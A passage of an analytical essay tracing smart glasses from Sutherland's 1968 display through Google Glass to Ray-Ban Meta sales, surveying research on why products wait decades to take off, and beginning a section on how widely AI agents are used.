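
Smart glasses are spectacles with a built-in computer. Some have a small screen in the lens, but most of those on sale have only a camera, microphones and speakers. The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built a see-through head-mounted display in 1968, so the wait is already 58 years if counted from then. Sales jumped in 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, and EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). The wait may not be over, though, because none of those pairs does what Sutherland's machine did.

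### From Sutherland's display to Google Glass

*A head-mounted three dimensional display* (1968) describes Sutherland's machine, which was meant to show the wearer "a perspective image which changes as he moves". Two miniature cathode-ray tubes, one for each eye, laid line drawings over the wearer's view of the room. A sensor tracked the head, and the computer redrew the lines so that a drawn object seemed to stay in place. One version of the sensor was a mechanical arm attached to the ceiling, so the wearer could move only a few feet.

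In the early 1980s Steve Mann, a Canadian inventor, began building computers he could wear, with a display on his head. In 1994 he streamed pictures from a head-worn camera to the web. By then an American company, Reflection Technology, had started selling the Private Eye, a tiny red screen that sat in front of one eye. Thad Starner, a student at MIT, used it in a computer he wore every day from 1993, and he later became a technical lead on Google Glass.

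Google showed Glass in 2012 and began selling it to selected developers and enthusiasts in 2013 for $1,500. It opened sales to any American adult in May 2014. A small prism above the right eye showed messages, directions and search results, and a camera beside it took photos and video. Google promised a day of typical use per charge, but recording video could drain the battery in about an hour.

Glass became notorious for its camera. A bar in Seattle announced a ban in March 2013, before the public could buy the device, and members of the US Congress wrote to Google with questions about privacy. Google refused to approve face-recognition apps and publicly advised owners not to be "creepy or rude". It stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015.

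Besides raising privacy concerns, Glass was expensive and conspicuous, and it had few uses. The later workplace version avoided most of these problems. Factory workers did not film strangers, and they had a clear use for a screen that showed instructions while their hands were busy. Jay Kothari, who ran the project, wrote in 2017 that the tractor maker AGCO had cut production time on complex assemblies by 25% with it. Google lowered the price to $999 in 2019 but stopped selling the workplace version too in March 2023.

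### The consumer models compared

The table gives US launch prices and the makers' own battery life figures. Weights are approximate because they vary with the frame.

| Device | On sale | Price | Weight | Battery life | Main functions | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass | 2013 | $1,500 | 40 g | A day of typical use | Small screen, camera, voice commands | Never published |
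| Snap Spectacles | 2016 | $130 | 50 g | 100 ten-second clips | Video for Snapchat | Over 150,000 in about a year |
| Ray-Ban Stories | 2021 | $299 | 50 g | 6 hours | Photos, video, music, calls | About 300,000 by February 2023 |
| Ray-Ban Meta | 2023 | $299 | 50 g | 4 hours | The same, plus live streaming and an AI assistant | 2 million by February 2025 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | 2025 | $799 | 69 g | 6 hours | The same, plus a screen in the right lens | Not published separately |

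The two-million figure comes from EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025). The Wall Street Journal took the sales figure for Ray-Ban Stories from internal Meta documents in 2023. Those documents showed only about 27,000 monthly users, less than a tenth of the number sold.

### What changed between Glass and Ray-Ban Meta

Ray-Ban Meta did less than Glass. It had no screen, so Meta could hide the electronics inside a Wayfarer, a frame Ray-Ban has sold since the 1950s. It cost a fifth as much as Glass. Buyers could try it on and order prescription lenses in shops where they already bought glasses. EssilorLuxottica had 19,686 stores in June 2026, including LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut, according to its *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026).

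Google saw the value of a familiar brand. In March 2014 it partnered with Luxottica, which owned Ray-Ban and later merged with the lens maker Essilor, to design and sell frames for Glass. Google ended consumer sales of Glass ten months later, so the partnership had little time to show results.

Two less successful products help separate the effects of the changes. Snap's Spectacles had no screen and cost less than half as much as Ray-Ban Meta, but Snap made far too many and took a charge of about $40 million for unsold stock and cancelled orders. The Spectacles came in bright, toy-like frames and were useful only to people who posted on Snapchat. Ray-Ban Stories is the closer comparison because it had the same price and style of frame as Ray-Ban Meta and was sold in the same shops. Ray-Ban Meta still sold nearly seven times as many pairs in about the same time.

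Something else must therefore explain the difference between those two. Ray-Ban Meta had a 12-megapixel camera instead of a 5-megapixel one, better sound, and an assistant that answered spoken questions. From April 2024, American owners could also ask the assistant about whatever the camera was pointing at. EssilorLuxottica reported a "strong acceleration in 2024", which fits the idea that AI drove sales, but the companies were also adding styles and countries at the time. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint credits Meta's more recent growth to new Ray-Ban versions, more countries, shop promotions and cheaper models, and does not mention the assistant.

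The low price may also depend on Meta's willingness to lose money. Reality Labs, the division that makes its glasses and virtual-reality headsets, lost $17.7 billion in 2024. EssilorLuxottica said smart glasses and American tariffs reduced its 2025 profit margin.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Growth was very fast until mid-2026 and then slowed. In the table, "AI glasses" is the industry's name for smart glasses with an AI assistant, with or without a display.

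| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EssilorLuxottica | 2025 | AI glasses sold | More than 7 million |
| Omdia | First half of 2026 | AI glasses shipped, all makers | 4.2 million, up 127% |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | AI glasses shipped, all makers | Up 263% |
| EssilorLuxottica | Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue from AI glasses | Almost doubled |
| EssilorLuxottica | Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue from AI glasses and hearing glasses | Up 20% |
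| CINNO | Third quarter of 2026 | AI and AR devices sold in China | 240,000, up 10% |

Omdia and Counterpoint, the two research firms, disagree widely on shipments. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) implies that all makers together shipped about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If so, Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold over five million of that year's seven million pairs in the second half, more than the whole market shipped in the first half of 2026. Christmas sales could explain a drop that large. But Counterpoint, whose headline figure Tang (2026) reported in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, found that shipments of glasses without a display rose 22% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

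Counterpoint's growth rates, applied to the seven million, imply that Meta shipped about 6.4 million pairs in the first half of 2026, but Omdia's total for all makers is only 4.2 million. EssilorLuxottica's accounts fit Omdia's figure better. If shipments had more than tripled while revenue only doubled, revenue per pair would have fallen by over 40%. The cheaper range, Meta Glasses at $299, went on sale only on 23 June, probably too late to explain such a drop.

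Sales growth slowed in the third quarter. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports 20% growth for wearables, a category that includes both the Meta glasses and Nuance Audio, the company's glasses for people with hearing loss. The Reuters report *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, reprinted by KSL, confirms that sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year.

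Growth slowed partly because the company was now comparing itself with the first months of its own boom. Its chief executive, Francesco Milleri, had warned analysts in July about this difficult comparison, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Essilux*. He also said the company wanted to reach younger buyers who care more about price. Cheaper models bring in less money per pair, so the number of pairs sold may have grown faster than 20%. Some buyers may also be waiting for rival glasses with Google's Gemini assistant, due by the end of 2026.

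Sales growth also slowed in China, from 108% in the first quarter to 10% in the third, mainly because of weak sales of glasses without a display, according to 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026).

### Have smart glasses taken off?

Sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses rose from at most two million pairs in 2024 to more than seven million in 2025, an increase of at least 250%. That is a very large jump for a base of that size by Golder and Tellis's rule.

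The average penetration at takeoff, 1.7%, would be about 2.3 million American households today. There are no published figures for American sales of smart glasses, so any estimate is rough. By the end of 2025, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica had sold about 9.3 million pairs worldwide, including Ray-Ban Stories. If a quarter of them went to American households that each bought one pair, penetration was already about 1.7%. If the share was 43%, which is North America's share of EssilorLuxottica's total revenue, penetration was close to 3%. Returns and replacements would lower both estimates somewhat.

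Smart glasses without a display therefore probably took off in the United States in 2025, but it is less certain that the jump in sales will last. Sales of 3D televisions also jumped before the product failed. Even a drop in sales would not prove that smart glasses had failed, since such drops are common after takeoff. The sales figures also don't measure whether owners keep wearing the glasses, and most buyers of Ray-Ban Stories did not.

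Glasses with a display are much further behind. Horne reports Counterpoint figures showing that shipments rose 449% in the first half of 2026, but these models were still only 4% of all AI glasses. That is roughly 170,000 pairs worldwide using Omdia's total, or 280,000 using the total implied by Counterpoint's growth rates. The Chinese company Rokid had 41% of this segment and Meta had 37%. Sales are low partly because supply is limited. In January 2026, Meta postponed the international launch of its display model because it couldn't make enough.

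China is the exception. Self-contained glasses with a display made up 34% of the devices sold there in the third quarter, compared with 22% for glasses without one. That was about 82,000 units, more than double the number a year earlier. This is evidence that some buyers want a screen, though 82,000 is a tiny number in a country of 1.4 billion.

Demand for larger devices that fill more of the wearer's view is falling. Shipments of "XR headwear", meaning virtual-reality headsets and glasses that overlay images on the world, fell 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026). Sales of the glasses rose, but not enough to offset the drop in headsets.

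### Is it the same product?

The length of the lag depends on which function counts as the main one. Three candidates give three histories:

| Main function | Working prototype | First product | Takeoff | Wait since prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that stay fixed in the wearer's surroundings | Sutherland, 1968 | Microsoft HoloLens, 2016 | None yet | 58 years so far |
| A small screen that moves with the head | Mann, early 1980s | Private Eye, 1989 | None yet | Over 40 years so far |
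| A camera and sound in a pair of glasses | Mann, 1994 | Pivothead video sunglasses, 2012 | Probably 2025 | 31 years to takeoff |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Mann wore cameras before 1994, and someone may well have sold camera glasses before Pivothead.

Meta Ray-Ban Display belongs in the second row. Its screen shows messages, maps and captions in one corner of the wearer's view, much as Glass did, and the picture moves with the head. In 2024 Meta showed glasses called Orion that do what Sutherland's machine did, but each pair reportedly cost about $10,000 to make, and Meta did not put them on sale.

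It is reasonable to treat all three as one product. Makers of camera glasses have already solved several problems that display glasses share, such as fitting a battery into a light frame and persuading people to wear a computer on their face. The same companies sell both kinds in the same shops, so a person who buys a $299 pair now may choose one with a screen next time. If screens become cheap enough to include in every pair, the market for display glasses will have started with today's buyers.

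People who bought camera glasses in 2025 were mostly replacing sunglasses, earphones and a small camera. They did not get a computer display, and the sales figures are not evidence that they wanted one. The voice assistant is a useful precedent, since people widely use it for simple requests but have not gone on to hand it errands. It is safer to count camera glasses as a new product with its own lag and to leave the display as a censored case, one that has not taken off after 58 years. Recording both as one product that took off in 2025 would count a failure to deliver the original function as a slow success.

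Google seems merely to have been early with Glass if glasses without a screen count as its successors, since Ray-Ban Meta's sales jumped 12 years after Glass. But no successor with a screen has yet sold in large numbers.

### The privacy objections

Ordinary-looking frames made smart glasses acceptable to wearers but also made the camera harder for other people to notice. Ireland's data protection regulator raised this problem in September 2021, within days of the launch of Ray-Ban Stories, and asked Facebook (now Meta) to show that the small recording light alerted people. Meta made the light larger on Ray-Ban Meta and programmed the camera not to start if the light was covered.

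Neither change solved the problem. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media found a hobbyist who disabled the light for $60. Horne describes how wearers could also cover the light once recording had begun. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has recommended clearer recording indicators, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Any light also works only if bystanders know what it means.

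Smart glasses also raise concerns about face recognition. In 2024 two Harvard students linked Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face-search service, identified strangers on the street, and in some cases found their home addresses. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the students' software would work with photos from any camera. That is true, but someone wearing glasses gives almost no warning, unlike someone holding up a phone.

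Wearers give up some privacy too. Meta confirmed in 2024 that it may use pictures people send to the assistant to train its AI, and those pictures can include other people who never agreed to it.

So far the objections have done little visible damage to sales. Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, describes a near-constant backlash against Meta's glasses while shipments were doubling. Investors are more worried, and Reuters lists privacy among the reasons EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved in a year. Counterpoint expects privacy concerns to slow the market in the near term without stopping it, and predicts more designs without cameras. The company Even Realities already sells glasses with a display and no camera, and Meta is reportedly considering a pair with only microphones and an assistant.

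## What explains why some products wait for decades?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a working product can take decades to spread. It may cost too much, or depend on other products, new habits or technical standards that don't exist yet. The firm that developed it may give up on it. A large company may hold it back to protect an older product, and buyers may wait for a better version.

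The evidence for all of these causes is correlational. Researchers can't launch the same product twice under different conditions, so they compared 30 to 50 past products and looked for what the slow ones had in common. The samples are small and include only products that eventually spread, so researchers would miss any cause that permanently stops a product from spreading.

### Falling prices

The simplest explanation is that a new product costs too much at first and takes off once its price has fallen far enough. Let P0 be the price at launch, P* the price at which large numbers of people start to buy, and g the yearly rate of decline. After t years the price is P0e^(−gt), and it reaches P* when

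t = ln(P0/P*) / g

Golder and Tellis reported in *Will It Ever Fly?* that the price at takeoff averaged 63% of the introductory price, and that takeoff came six years after launch. This implies that prices fell at a continuous rate of ln(1/0.63)/6 = 0.077, or about 7% a year. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, found that inflation-adjusted prices fell by a similar average of 6% a year before takeoff. But the rate varied widely, and some products became more expensive.

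The table gives the wait in years for different starting prices and rates of decline.

| Launch price as a multiple of the acceptable price | Falling 5% a year | Falling 10% a year | Falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (the average at takeoff) | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 46 | 23 | 12 |

A high launch price that falls slowly can be enough to explain a wait of several decades. If the price falls 5% a year, doubling the launch price adds about 14 years, whatever the original price. Halving the rate of decline doubles the whole wait.

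A single acceptable price is a simplification, because households differ in how much they will pay. Suppose the most each household would pay follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of households within a factor of 1.65 of the median. As the price falls steadily, ownership then follows an S-curve. When 1.7% of households own the product, which was the average at takeoff, its price is still 2.9 times what the median household would pay. At g = 0.077, the price takes another 14 years to fall to that level.

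Kandler and Steele showed in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space* that a typical S-shaped adoption curve can be consistent either with differences between buyers, without any imitation, or with people learning from one another. A good fit to the Bass model is therefore weak evidence that buyers copied earlier buyers.

The best evidence that price explains the wait is that it helps predict when a product will take off. Golder and Tellis built a model from price, year of introduction and penetration that could predict the year of takeoff at launch, with an expected average error of 1.9 years. They also found that many products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100. But those prices are not adjusted for inflation, and $500 bought about five times as much in 1950 as in 1990. If affordability determined when products took off, takeoffs would not cluster at the same round prices decade after decade.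 Either buyers respond to the round prices themselves, or manufacturers choose them when they expect to sell in volume.

That second possibility is an example of a wider problem, called endogeneity, which Golder and Tellis acknowledged. Companies cut prices partly because they expect sales to grow, so a fall in price can be a result of the coming takeoff as well as a cause of it.

Price cuts do not always make sales take off. BellSouth cut the price of IBM's Simon phone to 67% of its launch level, close to the average level at which sales take off, but still sold too few to keep it on the market. Turbojet engine sales, by contrast, took off after three years even though the price rose in the early years.

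The formula fits the turbojet if it allows for improvement. If the amount buyers will pay grows at a yearly rate h as the product gets better, the wait becomes ln(P0/P*) / (g + h), where P* is now what buyers would pay for the version on sale at launch. A product can then catch on while its price rises, as long as the amount buyers will pay rises faster. If the price falls 7% a year and the amount buyers will pay rises 7% a year, the wait is half as long as the fall in price alone would suggest. Price records are not enough to separate the two effects.

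### New firms and better products

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argued that improvement matters more than price. The first versions of a new product are primitive, so few people want them. As more firms enter the market, they improve the product and adapt it to particular groups of buyers, and demand rises at any given price. In 30 consumer and industrial products sold in the United States over 150 years, the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than price did. "Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off," Agarwal said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*

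Additional firms can also help without improving the product, by opening more shops and paying for more advertising. A large company's arrival may persuade suppliers and buyers that the market will last. Bayus cautioned that this doesn't mean any single firm should invite competitors, since a pioneer may prefer a large share of a small market.

Bayus and colleagues later studied the same 30 products, allowing for price and the entry of new firms to affect each other. Prices fell faster in markets that many firms had entered, and fewer firms entered markets where prices were falling fast, presumably because they expected lower profits. Rapid price cuts could therefore delay takeoff by discouraging entry, whereas Golder and Tellis's results had suggested that cutting prices would bring takeoff forward.

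If the share of competitors that were new each year was ten percentage points higher, the estimated yearly chance of takeoff was nearly five times as high. Falling prices seemed to help too, but the margin of error was larger than the estimated effect in every version of the model.

However, the measure of entry almost guarantees this result. Bayus and colleagues calculated new firms as a share of all competitors each year, then averaged those shares over the years before takeoff. In a market's first year every firm is new, so the share starts at 100% and then tends to fall. If one firm entered each year and none left, the yearly shares would be 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, which average 75% over two years but only 13% over 30. The table compares this imaginary market with some real ones.

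| Market | Years from first sale to takeoff | Average yearly share of new firms | Share if one firm entered each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD player | 2 | 81% | 75% |
| Turbojet engine | 3 | 64% | 61% |
| Radio | 4 | 67% | 52% |
| Video recorder | 6 | 29% | 41% |
| Personal computer | 8 | 40% | 34% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 23 | 13% | 16% |
| Dishwasher | 30 | 5% | 13% |
| Electric blanket | 37 | 6% | 11% |

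The last column uses the same rate of entry for every market, yet its figures are fairly close to the real ones. A market has a high share of new firms partly because its wait was short. Among all 30 markets, the five with the highest shares took off soonest, and the four with the lowest shares waited longest.

The link between the number of firms and the length of the wait is less clear. Car sales took 19 years to take off, even though as many as 233 firms were making cars before then. Video recorder sales took off in six years, with no more than six firms selling them.

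Bayus and colleagues' correction for endogeneity also has a weakness. The standard method replaces price with instruments, which are variables that influence price but that the outcome cannot influence. One of their instruments was whether the price had fallen, which is only a cruder version of the variable it was supposed to replace.

The better evidence that the entry of new firms makes sales take off is that the number of firms rose before sales did in all 30 markets. The firms weren't simply following the sales boom, but they may have foreseen it. A product that is visibly improving attracts both firms and buyers, and firms can move first. Whether price or entry explains the boom is still unsettled, and both may be signs that a product is becoming good enough at a price people will pay.

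### Complements and networks

Some products are useless without complements, such as programmes for a television or other phone users for a phone. Among the 11 electronic products Kohli and colleagues studied, those that relied on new software or user networks generally took more than ten years to go from patent to launch, and the rest took less. The video recorder, CD player, personal computer, mobile phone, radio and black-and-white television took 13.5 years on average, while the digital watch, calculator, colour television, cassette deck and video game averaged five. The electric knife, trash compactor and vacuum cleaner needed no complements and went on sale within a year of their last patents.

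The difference is large, but it rests on 11 products that the researchers sorted after seeing the results. The cassette deck needed tapes and took only three years, so they had to treat it as an exception. Colour television needed colour programmes and took five years, so counting it as dependent on complements would narrow the gap.

Ortt and Egyedi looked for the same effect in their 50 products and did not find it. They scored each product on how much it depended on networks and compatible products, and the score had no direct relation to the length of either the development or the adaptation phase. Their result deserves more weight than Kohli and colleagues' split because they covered more products and rated each one. It is still surprising, and the most likely explanation is that a product can depend heavily on complements that already exist. A mobile phone needs an enormous network,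 but its first buyers in 1983 could call any ordinary telephone. By contrast, a Picturephone subscriber in Pittsburgh in July 1974 could see at most four other people in the city, because only five sets were left.

Stremersch, Tellis and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Indirect network effects in new product growth* that a large library of software matters less to a new device's success than people had assumed. Video recorders show how this can happen, since their owners could record television programmes without buying any films.

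*Empirical Analysis of Indirect Network Effects* compares Palm's handheld computers with those running Microsoft's software. By July 2002, software availability accounted for about 22% of Palm's sales advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, and price and features accounted for the rest. For illustration, if Palm devices were outselling Microsoft ones by four to one, removing the software effect would cut that ratio to about three to one, and Palm's share of the two from 80% to 75%. This modest effect concerns which handheld people bought, so it doesn't show whether more software would have persuaded most people to buy one.

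### Changed habits

The dishwasher had the longest wait in Kohli and colleagues' data. It took 23 years to go from patent to launch, and sales did not peak until 49 years later. Kohli and colleagues listed several possible reasons. The machine needed special soap, and manufacturers were still improving it after launch, for example by adding pull-out racks. It also had to overcome people's ideas about cleanliness and who in the family did the washing-up. The researchers suggested that products requiring a change in behaviour tend to wait longest, and gave the dishwasher and the room air conditioner as examples.

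The idea that changing habits slows adoption is plausible for the dishwasher but hard to test, because almost every new product changes some habit. The vacuum cleaner changed housework too, and it went on sale a year after its patent. An air conditioner, meanwhile, seems to require little new behaviour from its owner beyond switching it on. Unless researchers measure behavioural change before they know the outcome, they can always find a changed habit to explain a slow product.

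Habits also do not easily explain the 23 years before the dishwasher's recorded launch, because the public could not yet have been refusing to buy it. They could have caused that part of the delay only by leading manufacturers to expect that people would not buy it. They better explain the 49 years after launch.

Comparing countries gives a fairer test because the product stays the same while the buyers differ. *Global Takeoff of New Products* compared countries to test 12 possible influences on takeoff and found that culture and wealth were among the main drivers. Culture covers much more than household habits, but the result shows that the same product can take off much later in one country than in another.

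### Standards

Ortt and Egyedi mainly asked whether existing standards and regulations helped or hindered new products. A standard can rule out good designs, but it can also give engineers a specification to work from, allow equipment from different makers to work together and prevent a contest between rival versions. Text messaging benefited because it could use a signalling channel that phone networks already had. Jet engines were hindered because the British and German air forces were organised around propeller aircraft.

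For each product, two experts read its history and rated how many useful standards and regulations had existed beforehand. The ratings were uncorrelated with the length of the development phase (−0.01), but the adaptation phase was longer for products with fewer existing standards (a correlation of 0.30). That correlation was 0.51 among the 23 products that belonged to larger technical systems, such as radio and telephony, and 0.08 among the other 27, mostly materials and medicines.

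With 50 products, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.53. For the 23 products in larger systems, the range is 0.13 to 0.76, so standards probably help such products, though by an uncertain amount. However, hindsight may have biased the ratings. The experts read case histories that included the dates of launch and large-scale use, and knowing that a product spread slowly may have made them more likely to decide that it lacked standards.

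Ortt and Egyedi illustrate the effect with the mobile phone and the plasma screen. The mobile phone had many relevant standards and regulations and spread as soon as it went on sale, but regulation had already held it back for years. The Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies in the United States, was slow to assign any to mobile phones because broadcasters, the police and the armed forces also wanted the frequencies. Some observers put the delay at as much as ten years.

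Plasma screens had few standards and took 30 years to go from first sale to large-scale use. Several plasma designs competed, and a common standard might have ended that competition sooner. But liquid-crystal screens had also taken most of the market for single-colour displays by the 1980s, which a plasma standard would not have prevented.

Video recorders took off without an agreed standard, though agreement may have helped CD players take off a few years sooner. Video recorder sales jumped in 1980, according to Bayus and colleagues' dates, while manufacturers were still selling two incompatible kinds of cassette, Betamax and VHS. CD player manufacturers agreed on a single format from the start so that record companies would publish in it, and the players took off after two years.

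### Changes of leader

Golder and colleagues found that 76% of the firms that first sold a radical innovation never brought it to the broader market. They also found that each stage of development lasted longer when one firm led at the beginning and another at the end, probably because a new leader has to repeat work and rebuild a team. Losing a team can also stall a product within one company, as happened when IBM's successor to the Simon lost its original engineers.

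The link could also run in the opposite direction, since a long stage leaves more time for a leader to drop out. If every leading firm had a 5% chance of giving up each year, and a replacement took over with no loss of time, the chance that the leader had changed would be 23% after five years and 64% after 20. Longer stages would then tend to have more changes of leader, even though the changes caused no delay.

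Keeping the same leader doesn't guarantee that a product reaches the market quickly. AT&T had the money and the engineers to introduce the mobile phone, but the phone still took 21 years to get from demonstration to market.

### Companies protecting older products

AT&T had little reason to hurry the mobile phone to market, because a good wireless service would have competed with its landline network, arguably the best in the world. Ortt and Egyedi attribute the phone's long development phase to AT&T's interests and leadership and to the regulator's slowness, not to the complexity of the technology.

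Kohli and colleagues list the same cause among possible reasons for slow sales. A large firm may delay a product that would take sales from its existing ones. It may also fail to see that the new product has a market, as happened with successively smaller computer disk drives. The two reasons look the same to outsiders because the company does nothing in either case.

Nobody has measured across many products how often companies hold back a product that would compete with their own, and some large companies release such products anyway. Apple built a music player into the iPhone although the iPod was one of its best-selling products. The delay is probably longest when one company controls something its rivals need, as AT&T did with the telephone network.

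### Buyers who wait and factories that take time

People who expect next year's model to be cheaper or better have a reason not to buy this year's. *Production Capacity for Durable Goods* (McAfee, 2001) models competing sellers whose buyers all know when the price will drop to the cost of production. Until then, the most a buyer will pay above that cost is what it is worth to them to use the product in the meantime.

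At an interest rate of 5%, a device that never wears out and is worth $100 a year to its owner is worth 100/0.05 = $2,000 today. If the price will drop to cost in three years, the buyer will pay a premium over cost of at most 100 × (1 − e^(−0.15))/0.05, or about $279. If the drop is one year away, the maximum premium is about $98.

The same reasoning changes the threshold formula. Waiting a little longer costs the buyer some use of the device, worth b dollars a year, but it saves the fall in price and the interest on the money. Buying becomes worthwhile when the price P falls to b/(r + g), where r is the interest rate. A faster decline in price therefore lowers the price that people will accept. With b = $100, r = 5% and a launch price of $2,000:

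| Yearly fall in price | Acceptable price | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | 14 |
| 20% | $400 | 8 |

If buyers had still accepted $1,000, the faster decline would have cut the wait to three and a half years. Because they hold out for a lower price, the wait is more than twice that long.

There is little practical evidence for the theory that adoption is slow because buyers wait for products to get cheaper or better. Kohli and colleagues mention waiting buyers as a possible cause but do not measure them. Personal computers became about 20% cheaper every year between 1974 and 1982, which should have encouraged people to wait, but sales rose 291% in 1982, to over three million. Smartphones also improved every year, and people still bought them quickly.

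McAfee also shows why a product can spread slowly even if everyone wants it. A factory big enough to supply the whole country in a year would have almost nothing to do afterward, since most later sales would only replace worn-out units. He calculates that a single seller of a product that never wears out should take at least 3.35 times as long to supply the whole market as its factory takes to earn back its cost, or about ten years for a factory that does so in three. Citizens' band radio, his example of a product supplied too quickly, reached its full market in about five years, and sales crashed in 1977.

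Limited production can't explain most long waits. McAfee notes that mobile phones and video recorders spread faster than his model implies, even though they wear out. Shortages do occur, as with Meta's display glasses, but Snap made more Spectacles than it could sell.

### Why no single cause is enough

The room air conditioner launched in 1933, 22 years after its last patent in 1911, a gap almost as long as the dishwasher's. It needed few complementary products, ran on the same electricity supply as other appliances, and did not depend on other people owning one. Kohli and colleagues compared their slowest and fastest products and concluded that "no obvious lawlike generalizations emerge".

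One reason may be that a product has to clear several obstacles, and it waits until the last one is cleared. Suppose a product faces three, such as price, a missing network and an unready manufacturer, and each has a 10% chance of being cleared every year. Each obstacle alone would take about ten years on average, but clearing all three would take about 18. Removing one obstacle completely would reduce the average only to about 15 years, because the product would still have to wait for the slower of the other two.

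A product may have to wait until several conditions are met, which would explain why every proposed cause has some support and many exceptions. If a device needs both a low price and a network to connect to, for example, neither is enough alone. A study of one cause across many products will find a weak average effect, even if that cause was decisive for some of them.

### The three devices compared

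The table applies the proposed causes to handheld computers, voice assistants and smart glasses. The entries are judgements based on each product's history.

| Possible cause | Handhelds and smartphones | Voice assistants | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Simon $899, iPhone 3G $199, both with a contract | Free on phones that people already owned | Glass $1,500, Ray-Ban Meta $299, display model $799 |
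| Complements | Cheap mobile data and useful websites arrived years after the first devices | Errands need shops and restaurants that accept the assistant's orders | Phones and apps were ready, but a small screen had few uses |
| Habits | Small change, since most adults already carried a phone | Users had to guess what they could ask for | Other people objected to cameras on faces |
| Standards | The web gave every phone the same content | Each shop decides which assistants to admit | Little sign of a role |
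| Change of leader | BellSouth dropped IBM's Simon, and Apple succeeded 13 years later | Apple and Amazon followed IBM and Dragon Systems | Google withdrew, and Meta succeeded with a different design |
| Protecting older products | AT&T had been slow to build mobile networks | Amazon blocked another company's shopping agent | Little sign of a role |
| Buyers waiting | Little sign | Little sign | Some may be waiting for glasses with Gemini |

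Price is the clearest difference between the products. It mattered for smartphones and probably for camera glasses, but a low price was not enough to make camera glasses popular. Snap's Spectacles were cheap and still unpopular. Price also cannot explain why so few people run errands by voice, because voice assistants came free with the phone.

All three products had changes of leader, so these don't distinguish them. Firms mostly gave up because their products sold badly, so the changes of leader look more like a result of the long wait than a cause of it.

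The devices differ most in which obstacle was overcome last. For smartphones, it was probably the price of mobile data. For camera glasses, it was probably the lack of a frame that people were willing to wear and of enough uses to justify wearing it. Price and speech recognition stopped holding voice assistants back years ago, but running errands still requires them to work reliably over several steps and to have access to other companies' services.

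## How widely are AI agents used today?

AI agents have spread quickly among programmers and, more recently, other office workers, but few people use them for household errands. In September 2026, more than 35 million people a week used OpenAI's two main agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion who used ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. In surveys of American adults, the share who say they use agents ranges from 8% to 68%, largely because respondents have different ideas of what an agent is.

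### Prototypes and first products

A language model on its own only produces text. In an AI agent, the model proposes an action, such as a web search, a mouse click or a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or a person steps in.

Unlike General Magic's software agents of 1994, the systems in the table all use language models.

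| Date | System | What it did | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | Searched the web to answer questions | Researchers |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT | Split a goal into steps and worked through them | Anyone able to install it |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operated a computer by mouse and keyboard | Developers, as a test version |
| December 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | Wrote and tested code | Paying engineering teams |
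| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Filled in forms and placed orders in a web browser | Americans on a $200-a-month plan |
| February and April 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) | Wrote, ran and corrected code | Programmers |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | General office tasks | ChatGPT users |
| 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Works as an always-on personal assistant | By text message, only Pro subscribers |

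AutoGPT is the best candidate for the working prototype. Users could watch it pursue a goal over many steps, although it often got stuck in loops. WebGPT is a weaker candidate because it only looked up answers. The most reasonable choices for the first products are Devin for coding and Operator for errands. By this reckoning, the development phase lasted less than two years, about as long as for IBM's Simon phone and far below the average of 12.5 years that Ortt and Egyedi found.

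The length of the development phase depends on which systems count as the prototype and the first product. AutoGPT was free to download, so it could count as both, which would leave no development phase. But it required some technical skill and a paid connection to OpenAI's models. Counting from WebGPT would lengthen the phase to about three years.

Agents for general use are much newer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, and at a press briefing on 2 December it was still explaining how it would expand Dots, according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*.

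### What agents can do now

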